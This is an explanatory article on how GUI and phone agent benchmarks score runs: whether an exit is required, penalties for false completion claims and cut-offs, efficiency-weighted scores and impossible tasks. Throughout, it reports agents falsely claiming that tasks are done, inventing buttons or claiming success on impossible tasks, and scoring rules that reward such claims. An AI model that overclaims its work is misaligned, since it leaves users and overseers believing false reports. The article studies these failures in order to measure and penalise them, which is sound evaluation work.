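An agent that reaches the step limit may still have done what the user asked. Some benchmarks count such a run as a success and others as a failure. This choice can change how agents rank. In one set of results below, requiring an exit moves an agent from fourth place to last of seven.

### Three possible rules

A final-state rule counts a run as a success if the phone or computer is in the right state at the end, whatever the agent said. An exit rule also requires the agent to declare the task complete. An any-point rule gives credit if the agent reached the goal at any point in the run, even if it later undid its work.

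Suppose an agent has to turn on Bluetooth:

| What happens | Final-state rule | Exit rule | Any-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns Bluetooth on and declares the task complete | Success | Success | Success |
| The agent turns it on, then scrolls through the settings until the step limit | Success | Failure | Success |
| The agent turns it on, then off again, and reaches the step limit | Failure | Failure | Success |
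| The agent turns it on, then off again, and declares the task complete | Failure | Failure | Success |

The final-state rule measures what the user ends up with, and it doesn't penalise an agent whose completion signal the harness fails to recognise. Its main weakness is that whether a run passes can depend on when the harness stops it, as with an agent that keeps turning Bluetooth on and off.

Under the exit rule, stopping is part of the task. A user who has walked away, or a program waiting to start the next task, needs a signal that the work is finished. An agent that keeps acting may also do damage, like the one that kept adding Excel sheets. But the rule gives the same score to an agent that did everything except stop and an agent that never found the right app.

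An any-point rule distinguishes those two agents, and a badly chosen step limit can't take away credit an agent has already earned. But the rule can reward luck, since an agent that flips every switch in the settings menu will have Bluetooth on at some point. The rule also needs a check after every step, and that check has to test for the actual goal. Kodandaram and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to save a Word document as a PDF. It opened the export window and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. An evaluator who treated selecting PDF as the goal would give this run full credit, although no PDF was created.

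### What the benchmarks require

AndroidWorld almost certainly uses the exit rule, although descriptions of its scoring vary. Rawles and colleagues write that its checks inspect files, app databases, system settings and sometimes the screen. *HATS* (2026), a method for generating training data for GUI agents, describes a run as successful "if and only if" the final state matches the target, which, taken literally, would make an exit unnecessary.

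The best evidence that a run without an exit cannot count as a success on AndroidWorld comes from *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark's official evaluator unchanged. The paper reports that a task counts as solved only if the agent ended the run and the success check returned more than 0.5. The threshold matters for tasks with two parts, such as turning on WiFi and opening an app. Each part is worth half a point, so an agent that does only one scores exactly 0.5 and fails. The benchmark's developer instructions are consistent with requiring an exit, since they tell anyone who adds an agent to set a `done` property to true when the task is finished.

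The same software also includes MobileMiniWoB++, a set of 92 small web tasks. But for these tasks, according to Favreau and colleagues, the harness normally checks after each step whether the task is solved and ends the run if it is, so the agent doesn't need to know when to stop. Two success rates from the same software can therefore differ in whether they measure stopping.

The exit rule barely lowers the best current agents' scores on AndroidWorld. The agent built by Favreau and colleagues succeeded in 98% of its runs across three new sets of task details, so at most 2% of its runs can have completed the task but failed for lack of an exit. The rule matters more for weaker agents and harder tasks.

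OSWorld's rule is less clear. *PACT* (2026), a training method for GUI agents, used all 369 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps. It counted a task as successful when OSWorld's script returned the full score of 1.0. That description doesn't mention an exit, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that only the final state counts. The final state also can't be enough to score OSWorld's impossible tasks, where the agent should report the problem.

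A small test would show whether OSWorld, or any other benchmark, counts a run without an exit as a success. An evaluator can write one script that completes an easy task and then waits until the step limit, and another that completes the same task and exits. If both score 1.0, the benchmark doesn't require an exit for that task. Until someone runs this test on the version in use, readers can't rule out that a published OSWorld success rate includes runs in which the agent never stopped.

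MobileBench-OL (Wu et al.) states its rule most clearly among recent phone benchmarks. A run succeeds only if it meets all the task's conditions and ends with a "Complete" action. A run that meets the conditions but reaches the step limit counts as a failure.

The conditions can refer to actions or screens from earlier in the run. For example, the task of switching to a random profile picture requires a tap on "Change Avatar" and a tap on "Shuffle", whatever route the agent takes. MobileBench-OL thus checks whether the conditions were met at any point in the run, and also requires the agent to exit. An agent that changed the picture, changed it back and then declared the task complete could pass. Such cases seem to be rare, at least for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. When people reviewed its 1,080 runs, they found only five that the program had wrongly accepted and 22 that it had wrongly rejected.

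The exit requirement affects some comparisons on MobileBench-OL. On the 310 basic tasks, UI-TARS-7B (the predecessor of UI-TARS-1.5-7B) succeeded 145 times and Mobile-Agent-V2 144 times. UI-TARS-7B met the conditions in another 23 runs but didn't end them, while Mobile-Agent-V2 always declared completion. Without the exit requirement, UI-TARS-7B would lead by 54% to 46%.

MobileBench-OL also reports the share of conditions that an agent met, regardless of how the run ended. On the basic tasks, Qwen2-VL-7B met 19% of the conditions and succeeded in 10% of runs. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's failure to recognise when to stop. That may be right, but partly completed tasks can also produce such a gap. On the long tasks, the phone agent M3A met 18% of the conditions and succeeded in 3% of runs, and none of its failures came from completing a task without recognising that it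 was done.

*ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also requires an exit. It has more than 200 tasks in 34 phone apps and gives agents 15 steps. A run that reaches the limit without a completion signal is "Uncompleted", whatever is on the screen. One small model, UI-R1-E-3B, scored zero overall because it never gave the signal, even after completing a task correctly. Yang and colleagues link this to a lack of examples of the "complete" action in its training. A reader who saw only the success rate would probably conclude that the model can't operate a phone.

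ProBench also shows why the last screenshot isn't always enough to judge success. When the task is to buy the cheapest wireless mouse, the final screen may show a wireless mouse ready for purchase whether or not the agent sorted the results by price. For such tasks, the evaluator also receives a description of the agent's actions. With descriptions taken from the app's own screen data, its verdicts matched human verdicts 90% of the time, compared with 96% for tasks where the last screenshot was enough.

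*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 28 phone apps, which makes it possible to read the full state of the phone. It reports false completions and unrecognised completions alongside the success rate. It defines success by the verdict of a program that inspects the phone's state, but doesn't specify whether an unrecognised completion counts. Readers therefore can't tell whether to subtract those runs to get a success rate that requires an exit.

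MobileGym does address another weakness of state checks, which usually look only for what the task asked for. AndroidWorld's check for the text-message task, for example, might pass an agent that sent the message three times. MobileGym compares the phone's whole state before and after the run and reports any unexpected change. The share of runs with such a change ranged from 4.7% to 14.5% across nine agents, and it differed almost twofold even among agents with similar success rates, between 13% and 15%.

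| Benchmark | What the evaluator checks | Is an exit required? |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Device state at the end | Yes, according to Favreau and colleagues |
| MobileMiniWoB++ | Whether the task is solved, after each step | No, the harness stops a solved run |
| OSWorld | Score from the benchmark's own script | Not established |
| MobileBench-OL | Actions and screens during the run | Yes |
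| ProBench | Last screen, and key actions for some tasks | Yes |
| MobileGym | State of the simulated phone | Not stated |

### SPA-Bench: two ways to stop at the wrong time

*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) did not require an exit but recorded how each run ended, so readers can work out how an exit rule would have changed the results. It tested 11 phone agents on up to 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps. Seven agents used GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and four used smaller models trained for GUI work. All of them are now dated, so the results are more useful for comparing rules than for choosing an agent.

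For tasks within one app, the evaluation has two stages. The first uses text recognition to find words that should appear on the final screen of a successful run. It starts with the last screenshot and works backwards, so a run can pass this stage on a screen that the agent later left. In the second stage, GPT-4o judges from the screenshots and actions whether the task succeeded. GPT-4o could accept or reject a run in which the agent undid its work, so the benchmark doesn't strictly follow either a final-state or an any-point rule.

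This method's agreement with human evaluators had an F1 score of 0.926 on the English tasks and 0.884 on the Chinese tasks, where 1 would be perfect. A different method, used for tasks that span several apps, splits the run by app and judges each part in turn. Its F1 score was 0.845. The best agent completed only six of the 40 longer tasks that span several apps.

SPA-Bench records three reasons for the end of a run: the agent declares the task complete, the agent reaches the step limit, or an error occurs. Errors include invalid actions and replies that the agent's software can't read, for instance because the model left out the expected word "Thought:". The benchmark then calculates two error rates:

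premature rate = false declarations of completion / all declarations of completion

overdue rate = runs that reached the limit with the task achieved / all runs that reached the limit

The table gives the results for the seven GPT-4o agents on 150 English tasks, each within a single app.

| Agent | Declared complete | Reached the limit | Ended in an error | Premature rate | Overdue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
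| M3A | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0 | 0.244 | 0 |
| T3A | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.136 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| SeeAct | 0.200 | 0.773 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.276 |
| MobileAgent | 0.367 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| AppAgent | 0.327 | 0.507 | 0.166 | 0.347 | 0.197 |
| AutoDroid | 0.593 | 0.340 | 0.067 | 0.494 | 0.078 |

The two rates have different denominators, so they don't show how many runs went wrong in each way. M3A has a lower premature rate than AppAgent, but it declared completion far more often, so the rates imply 31 false completions for M3A and 17 for AppAgent.

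Chen, Yuen and colleagues see a trade-off between the premature and overdue rates, and suggest that it comes from each agent's internal threshold for deciding that a task is done. SeeAct is the clearest example, with the lowest premature rate and the highest overdue rate. Some trade-off is likely for any single agent, because requiring more evidence before it declares completion should lead to fewer false claims but more overruns.

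The evidence for a trade-off across agents is weaker. Spearman's correlation between the premature and overdue rates is only about −0.2 for these seven agents. MobileAgent has the second-lowest premature rate and one of the lower overdue rates, while AppAgent does fairly badly on both. Agents probably differ in how well they judge the screen as well as in how cautious they are, and better judgement can lower both rates.

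### What happens if an exit is required

The published rates are enough to recalculate success under an exit rule. Let C be the share of runs in which the agent declared completion, P the premature rate, M the share of runs that reached the limit and O the overdue rate. If no run that ended in an error succeeded, then

success rate = C × (1 − P) + M × O.

For SeeAct, this gives

0.200 × 0.900 + 0.773 × 0.276 = 0.393,

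which matches the published success rate. Requiring an exit removes the second term and leaves only the correct declarations of completion, which make up 0.180 of the runs.

In the next table, the success rates without a required exit come from SPA-Bench. The rates with a required exit are a recalculation and don't appear in the paper.

| Agent | Success, no exit required | Rank | Success, exit required | Rank | Successes lost, out of 150 runs |
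|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 0.640 | 1 | 0.640 | 1 | 0 |
| T3A | 0.487 | 2 | 0.447 | 2 | 6 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 0.433 | 3 | 0.387 | 3 | 7 |
| SeeAct | 0.393 | 4 | 0.180 | 7 | 32 |
| MobileAgent | 0.387 | 5 | 0.327 | 4 | 9 |
| AppAgent | 0.340 | 6 | 0.213 | 6 | 19 |
| AutoDroid | 0.327 | 7 | 0.300 | 5 | 4 |

SeeAct loses more than half of its successes and drops from fourth place to last. The top three keep their order, and M3A loses no successes because it always stopped when it completed a task.

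The size of SeeAct's loss matters more than its exact rank. Requiring an exit cuts SeeAct's successes from 59 to 27, while MobileAgent's fall from 58 to 49. Without the requirement, the two differ by one success, which chance could easily reverse. SeeAct's last place with the requirement is less certain than its large loss, since AppAgent has only five more successes.

The formula fits every agent in the table except AppAgent, for which it gives 0.313 instead of the published 0.340. The difference is about four runs, presumably ones in which AppAgent completed the task and then ended with an error, perhaps because the software couldn't read its last reply. Counting those four as proper exits would raise its recalculated rate to 0.240, but AppAgent would still rank sixth.

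The recalculation also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way under an exit rule. Their developers might have changed the prompts if tasks that an agent completed without recognising it had counted as failures, and such changes could have raised SeeAct's score the most.

The four agents with smaller models would lose almost all their successes. OdysseyAgent never declared a task complete, so its success rate would fall from 0.053 to zero. The rates for Auto-UI and CogAgent would also fall to zero, because all their declarations of completion were false. DigiRL would keep one success out of 150 runs.

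Overrunning wastes time and money even when it doesn't affect the success rate. SeeAct's successful runs, counting those that continued to the step limit, took 1.6 times as many steps as a human needed. M3A's took 0.92 times as many as a human, partly because it can type text and press Enter in a single action. SeeAct averages 41 seconds and 4.6 cents per step, so ten unnecessary steps add nearly seven minutes and 46 cents to a task.

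### Reporting both scores

A benchmark can avoid choosing between the rules by reporting two success rates. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with VIGIL, a test of 20 models in simulated homes. These agents move through rooms and handle objects instead of operating apps, but they face the similar problem of deciding from images alone when the task is done. Each agent must end its attempt with a report, such as "success" or "the lamp is on".

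VIGIL uses two scores:

W = share of attempts that end with the goal achieved

B = share of attempts that end with the goal achieved and a correct report

W − B is the share of attempts in which the agent achieved the goal but didn't report it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%.

Requiring a correct report as well as the goal can also reverse the ranking of models, as in the recalculated SPA-Bench results. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B achieved the goal in 39.2% of attempts, compared with 30.7% for the version that reasons at length before acting. With a correct report also required, the ordinary version scored 18.9% and the reasoning version 26.4%.

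A small gap between W and B doesn't prove that an agent reports reliably. An agent that always claims success would have almost no gap on tasks with a goal to achieve, because it would report every real success correctly, and its false claims would all be on attempts that already count as failures under both scores. In VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points, but false reports were a major part of its failures. An evaluator therefore needs the number of false completions as well as the two success rates.

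### Choosing a rule

An exit shouldn't be required if the purpose is to find out whether a model can operate an app. A score of zero for not exiting wouldn't show what UI-R1-E-3B learned about tapping and typing. The any-point rule shows whether the agent can reach the goal, while the final-state rule also tests whether it leaves the result intact. The final-state rule is usually the better default because it gives less credit for luck.

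The any-point rule makes more sense when something other than the agent can reliably detect success. For example, a shop's server might confirm an order, and the harness could stop the agent at that moment. The evaluation should then stop the agent the same way, as MobileMiniWoB++ does. Otherwise the agent might lose credit because it undid work after the point where the harness would have stopped it in practice.

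A person who watches the agent can also stop it once the work is done. The final-state rule is a reasonable measure of this kind of use if the person would step in before the agent does harm. But if the person has to watch every step, the agent may save them little effort, so the evaluator should report unrecognised completions separately.

When an agent runs unattended, a successful run must at least reach the correct final state and exit. Even then, the agent may have sent a second message or changed an unrelated setting along the way. The process matters particularly in software testing, where developers often record logs and resource use throughout the run, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A loop can distort those records even if the agent recovers and finishes correctly.

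One successful attempt is also weak evidence that an agent can work unattended. The agent built by Favreau and colleagues solved every AndroidWorld task in at least one of three attempts, but only 94% of the tasks in all three. While the first figure measures what the agent can do, the second is closer to what a user needs to know if nobody will check the result.

An evaluator who doesn't know how others will use the results can save the device's state after every step and record how each run ended. Anyone can then apply all three rules to the same runs. If saving every state is impractical, four counts are enough to compare the final-state and exit rules: correct completions, false completions, runs that reached the limit with the task achieved, and runs that reached the limit with the task not achieved. Failure reports and technical errors need separate counts so that they aren't included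 in those four.

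## Setting penalties for failure to exit and for false completion

Separate counts of each ending aren't enough to tell which agent is better. To rank agents by a single score, an evaluator can deduct points for bad endings. The MobiAgent test did this, but the size of its penalty is undisclosed. The sizes of the penalties determine which way of failing loses an agent the fewest points.

### What a penalty rewards

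Suppose a correct completion scores 1, a false completion −f, a cut-off run −n and a failure report r. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the task is done. If it declares completion, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)f.

If it has nothing useful left to do and runs on until the step limit, it scores −n. Declaring completion therefore pays more than running on when

p > (f − n) / (1 + f).

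It pays more than reporting failure when

p > (r + f) / (1 + f).

If n is at least as large as f, the first threshold is zero or negative. A false claim then never scores worse than a cut-off, so an agent that is about to run out of steps loses nothing by saying "done", even if it is certain that the task is unfinished. To prevent this, f has to be larger than n. A failure report also has to score more than a cut-off, or an agent that knows it is stuck would do better to use up its steps than to tell the user. Together, these conditions give the ordering

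r > −n > −f.

The table shows the thresholds for some possible penalties, with r = 0.

| f | n | Claiming beats a cut-off if p is above | Claiming beats a failure report if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | No minimum | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 70% | 80% |

The third row shows why agents need a way to report failure. An agent that can report failure gains from claiming success only if it is more than 50% sure it succeeded, while an agent like MobiAgent, whose only exit is "done", gains from claiming success if it is more than 25% sure.

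An evaluator can keep r at 0 without losing anything, at least if every task is possible. Subtracting r from all four scores and dividing by 1 − r sets the failure report to 0 and leaves the correct completion at 1, without changing the ranking or the thresholds. For example, f = 1 with r = 0.2 is equivalent to f = 1.5 with r = 0, since both require 60% confidence. With r = 0, a negative total means that the agent did worse than one that reports failure immediately on every task.

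These formulas assume that a cut-off run scores −n even if the agent achieved the task. Suppose it scored 1 instead, as it would under a final-state rule. Declaring completion would then be better than running on by

(1 − p)(n − f),

which is negative whenever f is larger than n and the agent has any doubt. The agent would gain by never exiting. A benchmark that penalises false completions more than cut-offs therefore has to require an exit for full credit.

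### Two agents on 100 tasks

In this invented example, agent A nearly always declares completion, while agent B often runs out of steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completions | 60 | 55 |
| False completions | 35 | 5 |
| Failure reports | 0 | 10 |
| Cut-offs | 5 | 30 |
| **Score without penalties** | 60 | 55 |
| **Score with n = 0.5, f = 0** | 57.5 | 40 |
| **Score with n = 0.5, f = 1** | 22.5 | 35 |

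Penalising only cut-offs widens A's lead from 5 points to 17.5, although A makes seven times as many false claims of completion as B. Adding a penalty for false completion puts B ahead by 12.5 points.

The cut-off penalty would also reward B for falsely declaring success. If B did this in its 30 cut-off runs, its score would rise from 40 to 55, even though it completed no more tasks. With f = 1, the same change would lower its score from 35 to 20.

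Someone who checks every result might still prefer A, which completes five more tasks and rarely reaches the step limit. B is much safer for someone who relies on the agent's own reports, because 37% of A's reports of success are false, compared with 8% of B's.

### The same problem in question answering

Language models face a similar choice when they don't know the answer to a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, declining to answer is never the best choice. With a penalty L for wrong answers, answering has the higher expected score only if the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L). The threshold is the same for a GUI agent with f = L and r = 0.

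Their experiment shows how scoring can penalize a useful safeguard. They had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, because the model also withheld some correct answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. A GUI agent that double-checks its work before exiting could face the same problem, because a plain success rate will make it look worse if the check blocks some correct completions.

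*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a penalty of 4 for wrong answers to systems that look up answers in documents, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. Because the systems weren't told about the penalty, their scores reflect their normal behaviour.

Agent benchmarks often create the same incentive. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failed run usually gets the same score whether or not the agent claimed success, so the false claim carries no penalty.

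The thresholds show what a score rewards, but an agent may behave differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored below a model that always abstains.

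A GUI agent may likewise respond more to having a failure action in its prompt than to the size of the penalty. Penalties can still influence which agents people use, because developers tend to keep the version that scores best.

### Charging for each step

Because wasted steps take time and money, an evaluator can reasonably deduct a small amount c for every step instead of applying a fixed penalty for cut-offs. On its own, however, this deduction favours early false claims of completion. With c = 0.01 and a limit of 50 steps, an agent that is cut off loses 0.5 points, while one that falsely claims completion at step 10 loses only 0.1.

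A separate penalty for false completion can correct this. If S is the step limit, a false claim scores worse than a cut-off at every step as long as

f ≥ n + cS.

With the numbers above and no other penalty for cut-offs, f has to be at least 0.5.

A step charge can also discourage an agent from checking its work. Suppose one more step would show for certain whether the task is done, but the agent has no time left to fix it. Compared with declaring completion immediately, the check gains

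(1 − p)(r + f) − c.

If r and f are both zero, the check only lowers the score. If f = 1 and the agent is 90% sure, the check avoids an expected loss of 0.1 for a deduction of 0.01. Even without a deduction, the step limit can penalize checking. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an agent that takes extra steps to verify its work on WebArena risks reaching the limit and getting no credit.

Reporting the number of steps separately is simpler. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, recommend keeping cost separate from the task score. Benchmarks should also report the average number of steps for successful runs alone, as Wu and colleagues do in *MatToolBench*, because an agent can look efficient overall by declaring completion too early.

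### Efficiency-weighted scores

Some benchmarks combine success and speed in one number. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, recorded how many steps people need for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and used these counts in a Weighted Efficiency Score (WES). Each successful run earns the human step count divided by the agent's, and each failed run earns zero. They average these values over all tasks and multiply the result by

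1 − (average steps in failed runs / step limit).

The multiplier is designed to favour agents that fail quickly. It treats an agent that quickly reports failure the same as one that quickly and falsely claims success.

In the two-agent example, suppose the limit is 50 steps, successful runs take twice as many steps as a human needs, false completions take 10 steps, and failure reports take 20. Agent A's failed runs then average 15 steps and B's about 39, so A's WES is 21% and B's is 6%. A succeeds only slightly more often than B, but its WES is more than three times as high, mainly because its false completions end runs early.

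The published scores also contain large reversals. With the same limit of 50 steps, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 completed 34.5% of the tasks and had a WES of 6.6%, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed 23.7% and had a WES of 11.0%. UI-TARS may have worked more efficiently, but without a count of false completions we can't tell how much of its advantage came from giving up early or claiming success too soon.

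*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers phones, computers and the web, uses a different measure called Efficiency–Quality Area (EQA). It treats all the tasks as one sequence with a shared budget of steps. EQA is the area under a curve that shows the share of tasks completed as the agent uses up the budget.

As written, this definition also favours early false claims. Take two tasks with a limit of 10 steps each, so the shared budget is 20. The agent fails the first task and completes the second in 2 steps:

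| How the first task ends | Budget used when the second task succeeds | EQA |
|---|---|---|
| False completion at step 2 | 4 of 20 steps | 0.40 |
| Cut-off at step 10 | 12 of 20 steps | 0.20 |

The false claim doubles the score. Task order also affects it. If the successful task came first, EQA would be 0.45 however the other one ended. Giving every run its own budget would remove both effects, but false completions and cut-offs would then be penalized equally.

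EQA also changes which agent ranks first on the benchmark's single-app tasks. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT-4o combined with UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest success rate, 26.6% against 25.3% for UI-TARS-72B-DPO, but UI-TARS-72B-DPO had the higher EQA, 19.6% against 18.7%.

### Partial credit

Partial credit shows how far an agent got before it failed. In GraceBench, for example, Zhang and colleagues report the success rate and, separately, the share of required screen transitions that an agent completed.

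If unfinished runs can earn partial credit, the false-completion penalty f has to be larger than the most they can earn for every false completion to score below zero. Suppose an agent completes four of five equal parts of a task and then falsely declares it done. With f = 0.5, it still gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points, so it could earn points on many tasks by doing the easy parts and claiming success.

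A stricter option is to cancel the partial credit. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives equal credit for each part of a task but scores the whole run as zero after certain serious errors, such as acting on the wrong video. An evaluator could treat false claims the same way, but the score would no longer show how much the agent had done.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separate scores for the work and for the agent's report about it. Three agents that each complete four of a task's five parts get the same credit for the work. The report score should be high for an agent that says which part is missing and low for one that claims to have finished. An agent that says it achieved nothing should also lose points, because penalizing only false claims rewards agents for leaving things out of their reports.

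### Objections to penalties

**Penalties are arbitrary.** No single penalty suits every use, and Kalai and colleagues agree that the real cost of an error depends on the context. But leaving out the penalty is also a choice, because f = 0 rewards a claim of success at any probability above zero. One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to decide how sure an agent should be before it tells the user that the task is done. If that confidence is t and r = 0, then

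f = t / (1 − t).

A confidence of 50% gives f = 1, 80% gives f = 4, and 95% gives f = 19. An evaluator might choose f = 1 for changing a wallpaper and f = 19 for paying a bill. A cut-off should carry a smaller penalty than a false claim because the harness can notify the user that the run ended unfinished.

A false completion and an honest failure report both earn no point for success, but a false completion also leaves the user believing something false. The extra penalty is for that harm, so it does not count the same failure twice. Penalties do double-count when several cover the same harm. With a step charge of c = 0.01 and a cut-off penalty of n = 0.5, an agent cut off at step 50 loses a full point for failing to stop, half from each. Assigning each run a single ending and choosing one of the two charges avoids this.

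The most serious objection is that penalties hide capability. Agent A's 22.5 points are about what an agent would score by completing 22 or 23 tasks and reporting failure on the rest, although A can do far more. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues for keeping the success rate as the main result and adding a diagnosis of each failure, which would preserve the information about capability.

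Penalties can also magnify the evaluator's mistakes. In 16 of the 150 failures that the same paper audited, the evaluator had wrongly rejected the agent's work. If the agent declared completion, it loses 1 + f points from such a mistake instead of 1. If 10.7% of the false completions in the two-agent example were actually correct, fixing the verdicts would raise A's score from 22.5 to about 30 and B's from 35 to about 36. This would halve B's lead, so it is sensible to recheck apparent false completions before deducting points.

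An evaluator could avoid these objections by publishing a full table of endings with no penalties, so that readers could apply their own. Developers already publish some of this information. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims. But many readers will look only at the headline number. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that separate tests for false answers have little influence as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. Publishing a success rate, a table of endings and one penalised score together would give readers the detail and still penalise false claims.

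### Checking whether the ranking survives

A ranking that depends on one exact penalty is weak evidence that one agent is better. In the two-agent example, with r = 0, B leads when

f > (1 + 5n) / 6.

With n = 0.5, B leads only when f is above 0.58, which corresponds to a required confidence of about 37%. Anyone who wants an agent to be at least 50% sure should therefore prefer B. Setting f above n doesn't guarantee that B leads, since A would lead by 1.5 points with f = 0.2 and n = 0.1.

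SPA-Bench reports rates in enough detail to run the same check on real agents. The table shows recalculated totals for the seven GPT-4o agents on 150 tasks. A run earns a point only if the agent correctly declares the task complete, and runs that ended in an error score zero.

| Agent | No penalties | n = 0.5, f = 0 | n = 0.5, f = 1 | n = 0.5, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 96 | 84.5 | 53.5 | 22.5 |
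| T3A | 67 | 45 | 6 | −33 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 58 | 26.5 | −2.5 | −31.5 |
| MobileAgent | 49 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| AutoDroid | 45 | 19.5 | −24.5 | −68.5 |
| AppAgent | 32 | −6 | −23 | −40 |
| SeeAct | 27 | −31 | −34 | −37 |

M3A comes first in every column, but the order below it is much less stable. AutoDroid rises from fifth to fourth when only cut-offs lose points, then falls to last with f = 2 because almost half of its claims were false. MobileAgent rarely makes false claims and climbs from fourth to second. These results support choosing M3A from this group, but the best alternative depends on how much a false claim matters. With f = 1, five of the seven agents would have scored better by reporting failure on every task.

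Penalties also make scores noisier, because each run can move the total further. If the runs in the two-agent example are independent, the difference between A and B with n = 0.5 and f = 1 has a standard error of about 12 points. B's lead of 12.5 points could easily be chance, and halving the standard error would take about 400 tasks. Repeating each task and comparing the agents task by task also help. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used both methods on OSWorld in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*.

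### A reporting template

Some categories in a table of endings need explicit definitions. For example, agents may refuse in ordinary text instead of using the failure action. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) counted such replies as failure reports if they contained any phrase from a list that includes "cannot complete" and "not visible". The list also includes "feasible", so a reply that calls the task feasible could count as a failure report.

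The harness can also change the number of false completions. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), when a model trained for GUI work first made an unverified claim of completion, the harness prompted it to continue, and only a second claim ended the run. Counting only how runs end would miss a false claim that the agent later corrected.

Runs that end after too many invalid actions also need their own row, as in the VIGIL test by Chen and colleagues.

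A report on a GUI agent could use the following template:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks, attempts per task |
| Limits | Steps, time, cost and repetition rules, and what counts as a step |
| Exits | Which exit actions the agent had, whether it knew the scoring rule, and what happened after a false claim |
| Endings | Correct completions, false completions, failure reports, cut-offs with the task achieved, cut-offs with the task not achieved, invalid actions and technical errors, adding up to all runs |
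| Definitions | When a text reply counts as a failure report, and whether "achieved" means at any point or at the end |
| Success | Success rate with and without a required exit |
| False claims | Share of all runs, and share of all claims of completion |
| Progress and cost | Partial credit, time, money, and average steps for all runs and for successful runs |
| Checker errors | How many verdicts people reviewed, and how many were wrong in each direction |
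| Penalised score | The values of f, n and r, the confidence they require, and the margin of error |
| Ranking check | Scores for several values of f and n, and the values at which agents change places |

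## Scoring tasks that cannot be completed

Most of the tasks discussed so far can be completed, so an agent that never reports failure loses few points on them. But users sometimes request tasks that cannot be completed, because the item they want does not exist, the instruction contradicts itself, or the app lacks the feature or blocks access to it. The agent should then stop and report the problem, and only a test that includes such tasks can show whether it does.

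An agent may not use a failure action even when it has one. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, set goals that agents couldn't achieve and gave them ways to report this. Agents often invented buttons, filled in the wrong fields, skipped the impossible step or reported success instead.

On an impossible task, a failure report deserves the same full point as a correct completion elsewhere.

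### Conflicting instructions on phone screens

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (September 2026) tested this with instructions that conflict with themselves or with the screen. The researchers took screenshots, instructions and correct actions from three collections of phone tasks, then had Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the instructions so that each contained exactly one conflict.

An internal conflict is visible from the instruction alone, as when the user asks the agent to click "Delete" to save a file. A screen conflict is visible only from the screenshot, as when the user wants the item under $500 and the only item costs $842.03. Two people checked every rewritten instruction and fixed or discarded 20% of the internal conflicts and 13% of the screen conflicts. A third person then reviewed 100 samples of each type and approved 95 of the internal conflicts and 98 of the screen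 conflicts.

The test contained 1,800 feasible instructions, 822 internal conflicts and 874 screen conflicts, each covering a single step. On a conflict, the model succeeded only if it ended the task with a failure status. The study counted the model as carrying on if it chose the type of action that the original instruction required, such as a click.

| Model | Correct on possible tasks | Stopped, internal / screen | Carried on, internal / screen | Stopped with extra prompt, internal / screen |
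|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 81% / 83% | 1% / 1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 78% | 5% / 5% | 77% / 77% | 24% / 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77% | 9% / 7% | 67% / 67% | 47% / 37% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 4% / 1% | 76% / 74% | 51% / 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 10% / 7% | 72% / 67% | 35% / 28% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 75% | 1% / 2% | 81% / 83% | 2% / 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 10% / 13% | 74% / 68% | 39% / 42% |
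| GLM-4.5V | 74% | 14% / 4% | 70% / 72% | 30% / 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% / 12% | 47% / 70% | 59% / 42% |
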